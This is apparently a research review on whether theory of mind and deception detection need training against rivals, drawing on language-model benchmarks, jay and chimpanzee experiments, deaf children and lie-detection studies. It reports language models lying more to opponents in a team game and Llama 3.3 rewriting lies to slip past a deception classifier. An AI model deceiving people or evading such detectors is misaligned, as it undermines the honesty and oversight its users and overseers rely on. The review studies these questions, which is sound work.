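Language models also do most of their training without a rival. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews the dispute over whether these models have theory of mind. Michal Kosinski tested 11 models on stories like the one about Anna's keys. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Other researchers soon reported model scores at or above adult level.

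Critics then altered the stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. When the bag was made transparent, she should have expected popcorn, but models that had passed the original version still answered "chocolate". People also do worse on altered stories, though the models' scores fell further. A model might also answer wrongly because it doesn't understand that people can see through a transparent bag, which is a failure of physical reasoning rather than theory of mind.

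Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that researchers who disagree about whether models have theory of mind are often asking different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it works them out in the same way. A model can do the first without the second, just as someone can look up a product in a table without multiplying. Developers may also train a new model on the stories that the last one got wrong, which teaches it the answers to those stories without teaching it how to work them out.

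Open models, whose inner workings anyone can examine, make this easier to check. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 of them on 192 short passages. Each passage ended with a sentence such as "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible places:

log-odds = log₂(*P*(old place) / *P*(new place)).

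If a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "box", the old location, and 0.1 to "basket", the base-2 log-odds of "box" over "basket" are 2. The log-odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language account for some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to what others know. That conclusion depends on the models they tested, which were much weaker than the best of 2026.

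The ability also takes a lot of text to develop. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested copies of OLMo 2, a family of open models, saved at different points in training. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved only late in the first stage of training. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve, and neither did any model in Pythia, an older family trained on about a tenth as much text. At the end of this stage, the two larger models did better than chance on false beliefs if the last sentence described what the character "thinks", but worse than chance if it described where the character "looks".

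Later training on example answers and preferred responses greatly improved the 13-billion-parameter model's results on the "looks" version. Neither method involves a rival. But the model remained easy to mislead. The word "thinks" made it more likely to choose the old place even when the character had watched the move. The model also made mistakes about the character who had moved the object and so knew where it was.

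OLMo 2 is a useful case because its training is unusually open. It developed some ability to track false beliefs without training against an opponent, though its performance was inconsistent. The strongest commercial models do much better, but their developers do not disclose enough to rule out training on competitive games.

### Other people's ignorance and one's own

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests whether a model can act on what others know. In a game between two teams of two, the model reads about people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. It is then told that a particular player will have to name the contents of one container, for one point. Before that player answers, the model can pass without losing points, or lose half a point to tell another player something or ask a question.

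Suppose the model's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and an opponent then replaces it with a ball. If the teammate has to name what is in the bag, the model loses half a point by telling them about the ball but gains a full point in return. If the teammate stayed in the room and saw the swap, telling them loses half a point and gains nothing. In other scenarios, the model has to name the contents after it left the room while others stayed behind. It should ask its teammate, because the contents may have changed.

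Ackerman tested 28 models released from May 2024 onwards. When they had to choose an action without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched people at tracking what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising what they might have missed themselves. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at everything. The human group was only ten people recruited through AI alignment channels, and Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the tasks are clear and can be done.

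Further tests on some of the more capable models, again without written reasoning, help locate the problem:

| What the model must track | Choosing an action | Answering a direct question | Choosing an action when told what everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 53.2% | 61.5% | 91.9% |
| Whether a teammate knows | 89.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 99.7% | 97.4% |

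The models almost always answered correctly when asked directly what a mistaken teammate believed. They could also act correctly in the game when the prompt listed what everyone knew. They had difficulty when they had to work out that knowledge and use it in a single step.

Some evidence also suggests that the models were tracking beliefs rather than matching familiar phrases. Their scores on the tasks about other players fell when a story contained more changes in what people knew, while adding the same number of irrelevant events had little consistent effect. Ackerman can't rule out that the models relied on memorised cues, since stories about mistaken people are very common in the training text.

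Training against a rival could plausibly teach a system to account for what it doesn't know, because an opponent benefits from whatever the system overlooks. Cooperation can also provide this practice, as it does in Hanabi. When they reason in writing, some models already reach human level on the self-knowledge task without further training.

When models reasoned in writing, they also lied to opponents more often and were better at choosing when a lie was worth half a point. The rules allowed lying but did not suggest it. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman thinks this may be due to training aimed at their character.

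### Predicting a player and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, introduced the terms literal theory of mind, for predicting what others will do, and functional theory of mind, for acting on those predictions. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts someone's behaviour will take the prediction into account when acting, but language models don't always do so.

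Their simplest example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that makes the same choice every time. They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts that choice correctly, and functional theory of mind by regret:

regret per round = (best possible average score) − (model's average score).

A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the program always plays rock, always playing paper scores 1 per round. Choosing at random scores 0 per round on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

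| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than at random. A newer model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.238 when the prompt included the opponent's actual next move, so the problem was not a lack of information about the opponent. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over the long record of past rounds.

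Training against rivals might not fix this, since the equilibrium strategy that self-play should reach in this game ignores the other player's habits. A learner needs opponents with different habits and a reason to treat them differently.

Training in reasoning did help. Riemer and colleagues tested a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Against players who always made the same choice, the Qwen model matched or beat the simple learning program in rock-paper-scissors and two other games. It was less consistent against players who responded to its moves. Where it played well, it played better than its stated predictions would have allowed, so a model can adapt to a player without being able to say accurately what that player will do next.

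Developers can also train for theory of mind more directly without a rival. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to 3,200 program-checkable questions about characters' beliefs. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains models on conversations with simulated users. It tests both whether the models understand beliefs and whether they use personal information to give better help, because a model can do the first and still fail at the second.

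### Working out who the other player is

An experiment with much smaller networks suggests what leads a learner to adapt. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other loses 1.

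The best strategy depends on the other player. Against someone who always cooperates, defecting for 100 rounds scores 200 and cooperating scores 100. Against someone who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, always cooperating still scores 100, but always defecting scores only 2. A player who doesn't know which opponent they are facing has to work it out from the opponent's moves.

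In training, each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with fixed, randomly chosen habits. Nothing told it which kind of player it was facing. The learners ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one feature at a time:

| Training | Result between learners |
|---|---|
| Varied players, not identified | Cooperation |
| Varied players, identified at the start of each game | Mutual defection |
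| Only another learner | Mutual defection |

This happened with two learning methods, in averages over ten runs. Weis and colleagues explain it in three steps. First, a learner that faces many unidentified players learns to work out how each one behaves during a game and adjust. Second, a player who adjusts is open to extortion, because the other side can reward it for cooperating while still taking more than a fair share. Third, when two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other toward cooperating. If labels identify the players, a learner doesn't need to adjust to their behaviour, so the process never starts.

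They also tested the steps separately. A learner trained only against the simple programs quickly found the best response to several specific strategies. A new learner trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort it. When two extortionists trained together, they moved toward cooperation, although with one of the learning methods some pairs later went back to defecting.

The first step is the most relevant to theory of mind. The simple programs had fixed habits and did not try to win, so they were not rivals in any useful sense, yet playing them was enough to teach the networks a form of opponent modelling. The conflicting interests of other learners mattered for the later steps, extortion and then cooperation. The opponent modelling seems to have come from variety and uncertainty about the other player, much as varied partners helped in Overcooked. But the networks were tiny,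 the game has only two moves, and having a record of someone's recent choices is far from knowing what they believe.

### Poker players with notebooks

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) studied language models that faced opponents only after training. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas hold'em against each other. The agents could keep notes between hands in half of the 20 sessions and received advice on poker strategy in half, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

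Lin and Hou graded the agents' notes from 0, if they said nothing about particular opponents, to 5, if they reasoned about what an opponent thinks of the agent. Notes at level 3 made if-then predictions, such as that a player who checks after betting is probably weak. Agents with notes typically reached level 3 or higher, with or without the strategy advice. Agents without notes scored 0 in every session. Lin and Hou conclude that lasting memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of behaviour.

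The design can't support that conclusion because the grades came from written notes, and the instructions forbade the other agents to write any. Those agents could hardly have scored above 0, whatever they had worked out about their opponents. The instructions also differed in another way. Agents without strategy advice were told to keep track of opponents, so it is less surprising that those with notes did so.

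The notes weren't clearly accurate either. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not reliably better than chance. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to describe. The more emphatic descriptions did tend to be of players who differed more from the average. Agents with notes also departed more often from a standard chart of opening moves, but the chart was designed for larger tables, so this doesn't necessarily show skilful adaptation.

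Even a better version of this experiment would provide little evidence about training, because playing poker did not change the models' parameters. Any ability they used to describe their opponents must have come from earlier training, probably in large part on text. A notebook may help a model use that ability.

### What text written by competitors carries

The success of language models counts against only the narrow claim that theory of mind requires an opponent in the training loop, because so much of the human writing they learn from comes out of rivalry. A detective novel, for example, shows a reader what the murderer wants the police to believe.

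Many false beliefs in text have nothing to do with rivalry. For example, a letter arrives late, a child looks for a toy that someone has tidied away, or a teacher corrects a pupil's mistake. Psychologists who study how language helps children understand minds have also looked mostly at features other than rivalry. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) lists verbs about mental states, the structure of conversation and certain kinds of sentence, and suggests comparing models trained on different kinds of text, such as text that is mainly dialogue. Hu, Sosa and Ullman discuss a similar proposal, to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe".

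Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on theory of mind, removing either those words or descriptions of rivalry from the training text. Researchers have filtered training text for other purposes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained without text about AI, to test whether such text affects their own behaviour. In models that also received extra text about well-behaved AI, the filter brought only small benefits, which shrank after later training. A similar experiment on theory of mind should therefore test the models before and after that later training.

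A useful test would need at least three models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of text. The first would learn from text with deception, bargaining, crime, war and competitive games filtered out. The second would learn from text with the same amount removed at random. If the first did as well as the second on false-belief stories and in games that require adapting to others, descriptions of rivalry would not be essential to these abilities. If it did worse, the filter might have removed too many stories in which people believe different things. To check this, the third model would use the filtered text with some of it replaced by stories about innocent misunderstandings. If that restored the ability, the first model had needed examples of mistaken beliefs, whether or not anyone had caused them on purpose.

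Such an experiment would be expensive. Rivière and colleagues found no sign of the ability in models that were too small or trained on too little text, so in a smaller experiment all three models might fail. A filter would also miss a lot, because writers who grew up among competitors may choose their words carefully even in a recipe or a love letter, and filtering by topic would not remove that. ToMnet's mazes avoid this problem because no person wrote the data, but an agent looking for a coloured square has few beliefs or goals to infer.

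## Do children and animals need rivals to learn about other minds?

Researchers can't raise a child without rivals, and they can't easily find text without rivalry in it either. But some animals and children have missed particular kinds of social experience, and their abilities give some idea of which kinds a learner needs.

### Competition and cooperation in evolution

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that monkeys face harder problems in dealing with each other than in physical tasks such as finding food. Before the 1980s, most researchers thought that intelligence evolved to solve those physical problems. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named Humphrey's idea "Machiavellian intelligence" in 1988. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, describes a young monkey that wants the food an adult is eating. It screams, its high-ranking mother drives the adult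 off, and the youngster gets the food. Despite its name, the hypothesis also covers friendship, alliances and making up after fights.

Moll and Tomasello, in *Cooperation and human cognition*, accept that competition drove the evolution of primate intelligence in general. But they argue that the uniquely human part, which makes language and institutions possible, came from cooperating toward shared goals. They cite experiments in which an adult suddenly stopped taking part in a joint task or game with children aged 18 or 24 months, or with one of three young chimpanzees. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to continue. None of the chimpanzees did, even when the task would have produced food. People had raised these chimpanzees, so growing up among cooperative humans was not enough to make them behave like the children.

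Computer simulations can show when it pays to reason about other minds. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, compared agents that reason to different depths in four competitive games. A zero-order agent predicts an opponent only from past behaviour. A first-order agent also considers what the opponent believes, and a second-order agent considers what the opponent thinks the agent believes. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players have both mostly played rock:

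| Order of reasoning | Expects the opponent to play | Because the opponent | So plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Rock | Usually does | Paper |
| First | Paper | Expects rock | Scissors |
| Second | Scissors | Expects paper | Rock |
| Third | Rock | Expects scissors | Paper |

The third-order player makes the same move as the zero-order player. Deeper reasoning can even hurt a player, since the second-order player's rock loses to the zero-order player's paper. A player therefore has to judge how deeply the opponent reasons.

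De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, studied trading between agents whose interests partly agree. Agents with first-order theory of mind made better offers than agents with none. Second-order agents did better still, because they allowed for the competing offers others might make. Orders beyond the second added progressively less, as they had in more abstract games.

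*Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by the same researchers, models a purely cooperative case. Two players try to move their tokens to target positions that only one of them knows, and that player can communicate only by moving a token. As in Hanabi, each player has a reason to consider how the other will interpret a move, even though they aren't rivals. So in principle, evolution could have favoured theory of mind through competition, cooperation or a mixture. But the programmers built theory of mind into these agents, so the simulations can't show whether an agent would learn it from playing.

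The evidence from animals doesn't clearly favour competition either. If life in a complex group drives the evolution of theory of mind, the species with the largest stable groups should be the best at it. Byrne points out that many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape, yet the evidence for theory of mind is better in apes. The evidence is also fairly good for some crows and parrots, whose longest-lasting associations are usually pairs. In Byrne's view, technical skill at getting and preparing food sets apes apart from monkeys.

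Evolutionary pressure also differs from what an individual has to experience. Evolution works like a developer who builds many versions of a program and keeps the winners. Even a jay that has never met a rival inherits a brain shaped by its ancestors' rivalries, so animal experiments can't refute the broad claim that competition is necessary at some stage, whether in evolution or in an individual's life. They can only test the narrower claim that an individual has to face rivals during its own life.

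### Jays that had been thieves

Western scrub jays bury food and steal what other jays have buried. A jay that is watched while hiding food can protect it by moving it after the watcher has gone. In *Effects of experience and social context on prospective caching strategies by scrub jays*, Emery and Clayton (2001) tested whether this behaviour depends on a bird's past. They compared three groups of seven hand-raised jays, which differed in what they had done in an earlier experiment. The first group had watched another jay hide food and then stolen it. The second had watched but never stolen. The third had stolen food after hearing, but not seeing, another jay hide it.

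In the new experiment, each jay had 15 minutes to bury wax worms in a sand-filled ice-cube tray. Either another jay watched from the next cage or a towel blocked its view. Three hours later, the jay had ten minutes alone with its old tray and a new one, and could eat the worms it dug up or hide them again. The table shows the average share of recovered worms that the jays hid again.

| Earlier experience | After being watched | After hiding food in private |
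|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole, tested in California | 44% | 6% |
| The same birds, retested in Cambridge | 28% | 8% |
| Stole without watching | 44% | 9% |
| Watched but never stole | 10% | 6% |

After being watched, the former thieves mostly chose new hiding places, which the watcher could not have known about. A further test showed that the birds were not just nervous after having company. The first group filled two trays in quick succession, with a watcher present for only one. When these birds later got both trays back, they re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4% of those from the other.

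This resembles an ablation, because all the birds had the same experience of hiding and recovering food, and the second group lacked only the experience of stealing. But Emery and Clayton tested the effect of a watcher within each group and didn't directly compare the groups. With only seven birds in each group, the difference between a clear effect in the thieves and an unclear one in the others might be due to chance.

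The experience that mattered was stealing from other birds. Emery and Clayton varied whether a jay had robbed others, not whether it had been robbed. Stealing provides an adversarial signal, since the bird that hid the food chose the place and loses whatever the thief finds. But the jays had learned as thieves and then acted as defenders, much as a program in self-play learns from both sides of a game.

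In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (2016), Emery and Clayton call this "experience projection", meaning a bird uses its own past to predict what another bird will do. They find it intriguing that the third group also protected its food. Those birds had never watched a jay hide food in the experiments, so their thefts could not have taught them that watching helps a thief.

### Mind-reading or stress

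Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, offered a simpler explanation. They programmed a "virtual bird" that cannot represent what others know and does not remember having been watched. A watcher makes it stressed, and stress makes it dig up worms and hide them again straight away. It later remembers more hiding places than there are worms, so it often searches in empty ones. These failures cause more stress, which makes it hide more food. The virtual bird calculates a risk for each tray,

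risk = *F* / (*F* + *S*),

where *F* is the total strength of its memories of failed searches there and *S* the total for successful ones. If the risk is above 0.6, it hides the worm again. With *F* = 7 and *S* = 3, for example, the risk is 0.7 and the worm goes back into the sand.

After some tuning, the virtual birds reproduced the effect of the watcher, including the result with two trays. The program did not simulate the effect of having been a thief. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that jays normally don't feel threatened by a neighbour who can't reach their food, and that only the thieves had learned that trays can move between cages. If so, the birds learned about trays from stealing, rather than about other minds.

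Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the stress theory with eight jays. Each bird hid peanuts in the same tray twice, once with a watcher and once without, and marks on the peanuts showed which session they came from. The jays were still more likely to move the peanuts they had hidden while watched. Stress about a tray can't easily explain this, because both sets of peanuts were in the same tray.

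Thom and Clayton then secretly emptied trays in which the jays had stored an average of about 14 peanuts. Finding the food gone should have been very stressful, but the jays hid no more new food than they did after a session with nothing to hide. This is good evidence against the stress theory, but it isn't conclusive because the experiment measured how much new food the birds hid, not how often they moved old food. It also didn't compare thieves with other birds, so it doesn't add to the evidence that stealing matters.

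A later study from the same laboratory gives more reason for caution. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) reported five experiments with a related species, testing whether jays hide food where a watcher can't see it and whether they prefer to hide food that the watcher has just eaten its fill of. Neither effect was significant, and in four of seven tests the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Some of the same birds had taken part, about five years earlier, in the original studies that did report these effects.

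The samples were again small, so Amodio and colleagues could have missed a modest effect. They also suggest that the birds may have stopped protecting their food because nobody in the laboratory stole it. This is speculation, but if it is right, animals may need occasional thefts to keep protecting their food, even if they can learn to do so in other ways.

*After 150 years of watching* points out that both explanations of the scrub jays' behavior, reasoning about minds and following a learned rule, rely on the same kind of experience. The distinction therefore matters less for the narrow claim than for what the jays learned, since a rule such as "move food after being watched" may be useless in any other situation.

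In one experiment, ravens learned to look through a peephole at a person hiding food, an experience that was not obviously competitive. Later, when a peephole was open and a recording suggested that another raven was next door, they hid food as if that raven could see them. They may have drawn on their own experience of looking rather than on having lost to a rival. But Emery and Clayton note that the sounds of an unseen bird might simply have made the ravens cautious.

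### What competition revealed in chimpanzees

Chimpanzees did badly in early tests of whether they understand what others see. They begged for food as readily from a person with a bucket over their head as from a person holding a bucket on their shoulder. When a person stared at the container that held food, none of six chimpanzees used the person's gaze to find it. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recount that such failures led researchers to conclude that chimpanzees do not understand the psychological states of others.

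Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello then made a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food. A barrier sometimes hid one piece from the dominant animal. Moll and Tomasello report that the low-ranking chimpanzee tended to avoid the food its rival could see and go for the hidden piece. It also understood that a transparent barrier hides nothing. In a second set of experiments, low-ranking chimpanzees took account of whether the dominant one had just seen where the food went.

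In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks* (2004), Hare and Tomasello gave chimpanzees two tasks, each in a cooperative and a competitive version, and the animals did better at both when competing. Moll and Tomasello think the cooperative versions puzzle chimpanzees because they spend their lives competing for food and have no reason to expect that anyone who knows where food is will point it out instead of taking it.

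These experiments show that competition can reveal a skill, but not that it created the skill. The chimpanzees must have arrived already able to work out what others see, and the rival gave them a reason to use that ability. All of them had presumably competed for food before, so the experiments had no comparison group that had never faced rivals. To find out whether competition creates the skill, researchers would have to raise some chimpanzees with plenty of company but no contest over food, then test them alongside others. In AI terms, Hare and colleagues added an opponent to the test and left the training unchanged.

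### Deaf children without early conversation

Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. These children often have little conversation in their first years, but they still compete with siblings and playmates for toys and their parents' attention. If rivalry were enough to teach children about false beliefs, deaf children with hearing parents should learn about them at the usual age.

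Children and animals generally don't need rivals to learn about other minds. *Language and theory of mind* (Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister, 2007) tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight on false beliefs, on what other people know, and on language. Deaf children of hearing parents were significantly delayed in theory of mind. Deaf children of deaf parents, who usually see sign language from birth, do much better in such tests, so deafness itself does not cause the delay.

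Deaf children's delay in understanding false beliefs is often temporary. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues gave a false-belief test to deaf children aged 4 to 16, and the 13- to 16-year-olds passed at a significantly higher rate than the younger children. The researchers suggest that the younger children had had fewer opportunities to learn about mental states.

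This evidence from deaf children counts against the claim that rivals are sufficient, at least for learning about false beliefs at the normal age. It is indirect because it depends on deaf children having ordinary rivalries, which these studies were not designed to measure. A child who can't follow conversation also misses more sophisticated kinds of rivalry, such as teasing, bargaining and telling tales. The studies provide little evidence about whether rivals are necessary, since the children who developed on time had rivals too.

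### Teaching children about beliefs

An experiment with three-year-olds comes closer to testing whether children need rivals. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding and colleagues studied children who had been unable to lie. They trained some of them on mental states, including reasoning about false beliefs, and others on physical concepts. They tested the children with a hide-and-seek game, described by Gao, Chen and Huang (2024), in which a child could gain by lying to an experimenter about where a sticker was.

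After the lessons about mental states, the children began to deceive consistently and were still doing so more than a month later. The researchers argue that the children did more than memorise the lessons, because they applied them to a new social problem (summarised by the Association for Psychological Science in *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*).

The lessons involved no opponent, so children can learn something they need for deception without practising against one. The experimenter in the sticker game was an opponent of sorts, but the children given the other training faced the same experimenter. However, all the children had lived among other people for three years and probably had some experience of rivals. The experiment therefore shows that this improvement didn't require rivals, but it doesn't show that a child who had never had a rival could learn to deceive.

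It also weakens the case for training without opponents as a safety measure. A developer who kept rivals out of training but taught a system about false beliefs, perhaps to make it more helpful, might still give it much of what it needs to deceive.

The effect also seems to work in the other direction. In 2018 Ding and others reported that training children to deceive in the hide-and-seek game improved their theory of mind. Practice in a competitive game can help a child understand beliefs, but so can lessons without such a game. Studies that measure theory of mind and lying in the same children, without training either, find only a small correlation between them.

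## Can a system detect deception without practising against liars?

Three-year-olds can begin to lie after lessons about false beliefs, without practising against anyone. Learning to catch liars may be harder to do alone, because a liar who knows which behaviours reveal a lie can avoid them.

### How well people spot lies

People are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research on 24,483 people who judged, without training or special equipment, whether others were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

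Professional experience does little to improve lie detection. In another meta-analysis from 2006, Aamodt and Custer found that people whose jobs involve catching liars averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for other people, and that accuracy had no clear relationship with experience.

One reason people are poor at detecting lies may be that lies leave few traces, and practice can't help much if there is little to notice. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people's judgments mostly follow valid cues, but that those cues are weak. They found this weakness to be a bigger problem than reliance on the wrong cues, which could come from beliefs such as the worldwide one that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018).

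Professionals may also lack feedback, since a police officer who believes a false alibi might never find out. Criminals may find out sooner, because they can lose money or freedom by trusting the wrong person. In *Suspicious minds*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2004) showed 52 prison inmates and 52 students videotaped witnesses who were either lying or telling the truth about an event. Only the inmates did better than chance at telling which witnesses were lying.

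However, the inmates outperformed the students only on lies, and they had a strong tendency to call any statement a lie. If half the statements were true, that tendency alone would not have raised their overall accuracy, so they probably had some skill at detecting lies. But inmates differ from students in many ways besides having more practice with liars.

In *Imprisoned knowledge*, Granhag, Andersson and colleagues (2004) asked inmates, prison staff and students about the signs of lying. The inmates' beliefs were the least stereotyped, which the researchers attribute to better feedback. Prison staff presumably meet many liars too, so meeting liars may not be enough without learning later who lied.

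There is also some evidence that experience helps with real cases. In *Detecting true lies* (2004), police officers judged whether real suspects were lying, and those who reported more experience interviewing suspects were more accurate. Officers who treated fidgeting and averted eyes as signs of lying were less accurate.

### Why people believe by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people are bad at spotting lies. According to the theory, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as examples of what can trigger suspicion. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI and fact-checking.

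Believing people by default works well because most communication is honest. Suppose 5 statements in 100 are lies. Someone who believes everything is right 95% of the time. Someone who tries to spot the lies with the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found is right only 60% of the time, catching two or three lies and mistaking 37 honest statements for lies.

Everyday life gives people little reason to become good lie detectors. An opponent changes that by lying often and punishing each mistake. But a developer can also make lies common by training a system on statements, half of which are false.

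### Learning from a fixed set of lies

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pools the results of 3,653 text classifiers, most trained on statements labelled as true or deceptive. It estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies, about 20 points higher than people achieve without help. Trained people who score statements for particular kinds of detail reach about 70%. Newer technology has made little difference. Transformers trained for the task were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical models, while large language models, which researchers mostly used without such training, were 1.2 points less accurate.

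Some of this accuracy may not carry over to new settings. Researchers tested only 24% of classifiers on an independent dataset, where average accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower. In some studies, accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed, as when a classifier trained on lies about opinions was tested on lies about intentions. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from a travel website and the fake ones from paid online workers. A classifier could do well on these by learning to tell the two sources apart.

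These lies are fixed, because the people who told them could not respond to the classifier. The results refute the narrow claim that detecting lies requires an opponent in the training loop, at least for fixed lies and at an accuracy of about 74%. They don't refute the wide claim, because many of the lies were produced by people trying to mislead someone.

### When liars change their behaviour

Once a detector is in use, liars can adapt to it. A small example shows how much this can matter. Loconte and colleagues convert the strength of a cue into accuracy with the formula

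accuracy = Φ(*g*/2),

where *g* is the difference between the average lie and the average truth, in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Liars tend to give fewer details that someone could check, for example. This cue has a *g* of 0.49, so a detector that used nothing else would be right about 60% of the time.

Suppose a detector uses five independent cues. The best has a *g* of 1.2 and the others 0.25 each. If the detector weights them in the best way, their combined strength is

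√(1.2² + 4 × 0.25²) = 1.3,

which gives an accuracy of Φ(0.65), or 74%. Liars then learn to match honest speakers on the best cue.

| Situation | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before liars adapt | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Liars drop the best cue, detector unchanged | 32% | 74% | 53% |
| Detector retrained on the new lies | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Without retraining, the detector does no better than an average person, because it still gives most weight to a cue that no longer distinguishes lies from truth. Retraining recovers only part of the lost accuracy. If the liars learn to hide the other four cues as well, accuracy falls to 50% and training cannot raise it.

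Deception detection is the strongest candidate of the four capabilities for needing an opponent. Before liars adapt, a cue they can easily drop looks just as useful in the data as one they can't. For example, a liar can add vivid description to an invented story, but would struggle to produce a receipt that matches the shop's records. Practising against liars who adapt would push a detector toward evidence that is hard to fake.

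A developer might get the same result without practising against liars by working out in advance which cues are hard to fake. Levine prefers to catch liars through outside evidence and confessions, which depend much less on how a liar talks. Training against an opponent is most useful when nobody knows which cues will stay hard to fake.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive lies directly in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They trained a classifier to distinguish true personal stories from deceptive ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, then rewrote stories to reverse the classification while keeping the meaning. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classification and its confidence level after each one.

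People got 52.7% of the lies past the classifier and Llama got 90.6% past it, but not all of this came from adapting. When Llama paraphrased the lies without being told about deception, 35.4% passed as true, and 53.8% passed on its first attempt to make them sound true. The researchers had also chosen only stories that the classifier first judged correctly with high confidence, so its confidence was likely to fall somewhat after any change.

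The experiment shows that a detector trained on fixed lies can fail badly against liars who respond to it. But the detector did not train on the rewritten stories, so the experiment does not show how much practice would have helped. To find out, researchers could train one detector on a fixed set of lies and another on the same number of lies from a liar who keeps adapting. They would need to test both against a new liar, because the second detector might have learned only its own opponent's habits.

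### Language models as judges

Without special training, language models detect lies about as poorly as people do, and they often favour one answer. In Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, early models labelled 67–99% of messages true, compared with 59–64% for people.

A model can also be biased towards judging that people are lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people. It called 71.7% of statements about friends true, but judged that more than three-quarters of people interrogated about cheating were lying. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one experiment it caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, it would be right only 53% of the time. On a set of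 interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the set contained a realistic proportion of liars.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether expert knowledge helps language models detect deception. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made 39,200 judgments of 700 statements, with each judgment guided by one of seven theories of deception. In half the judgments, the models could also consult passages from the theory's main publications. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference.

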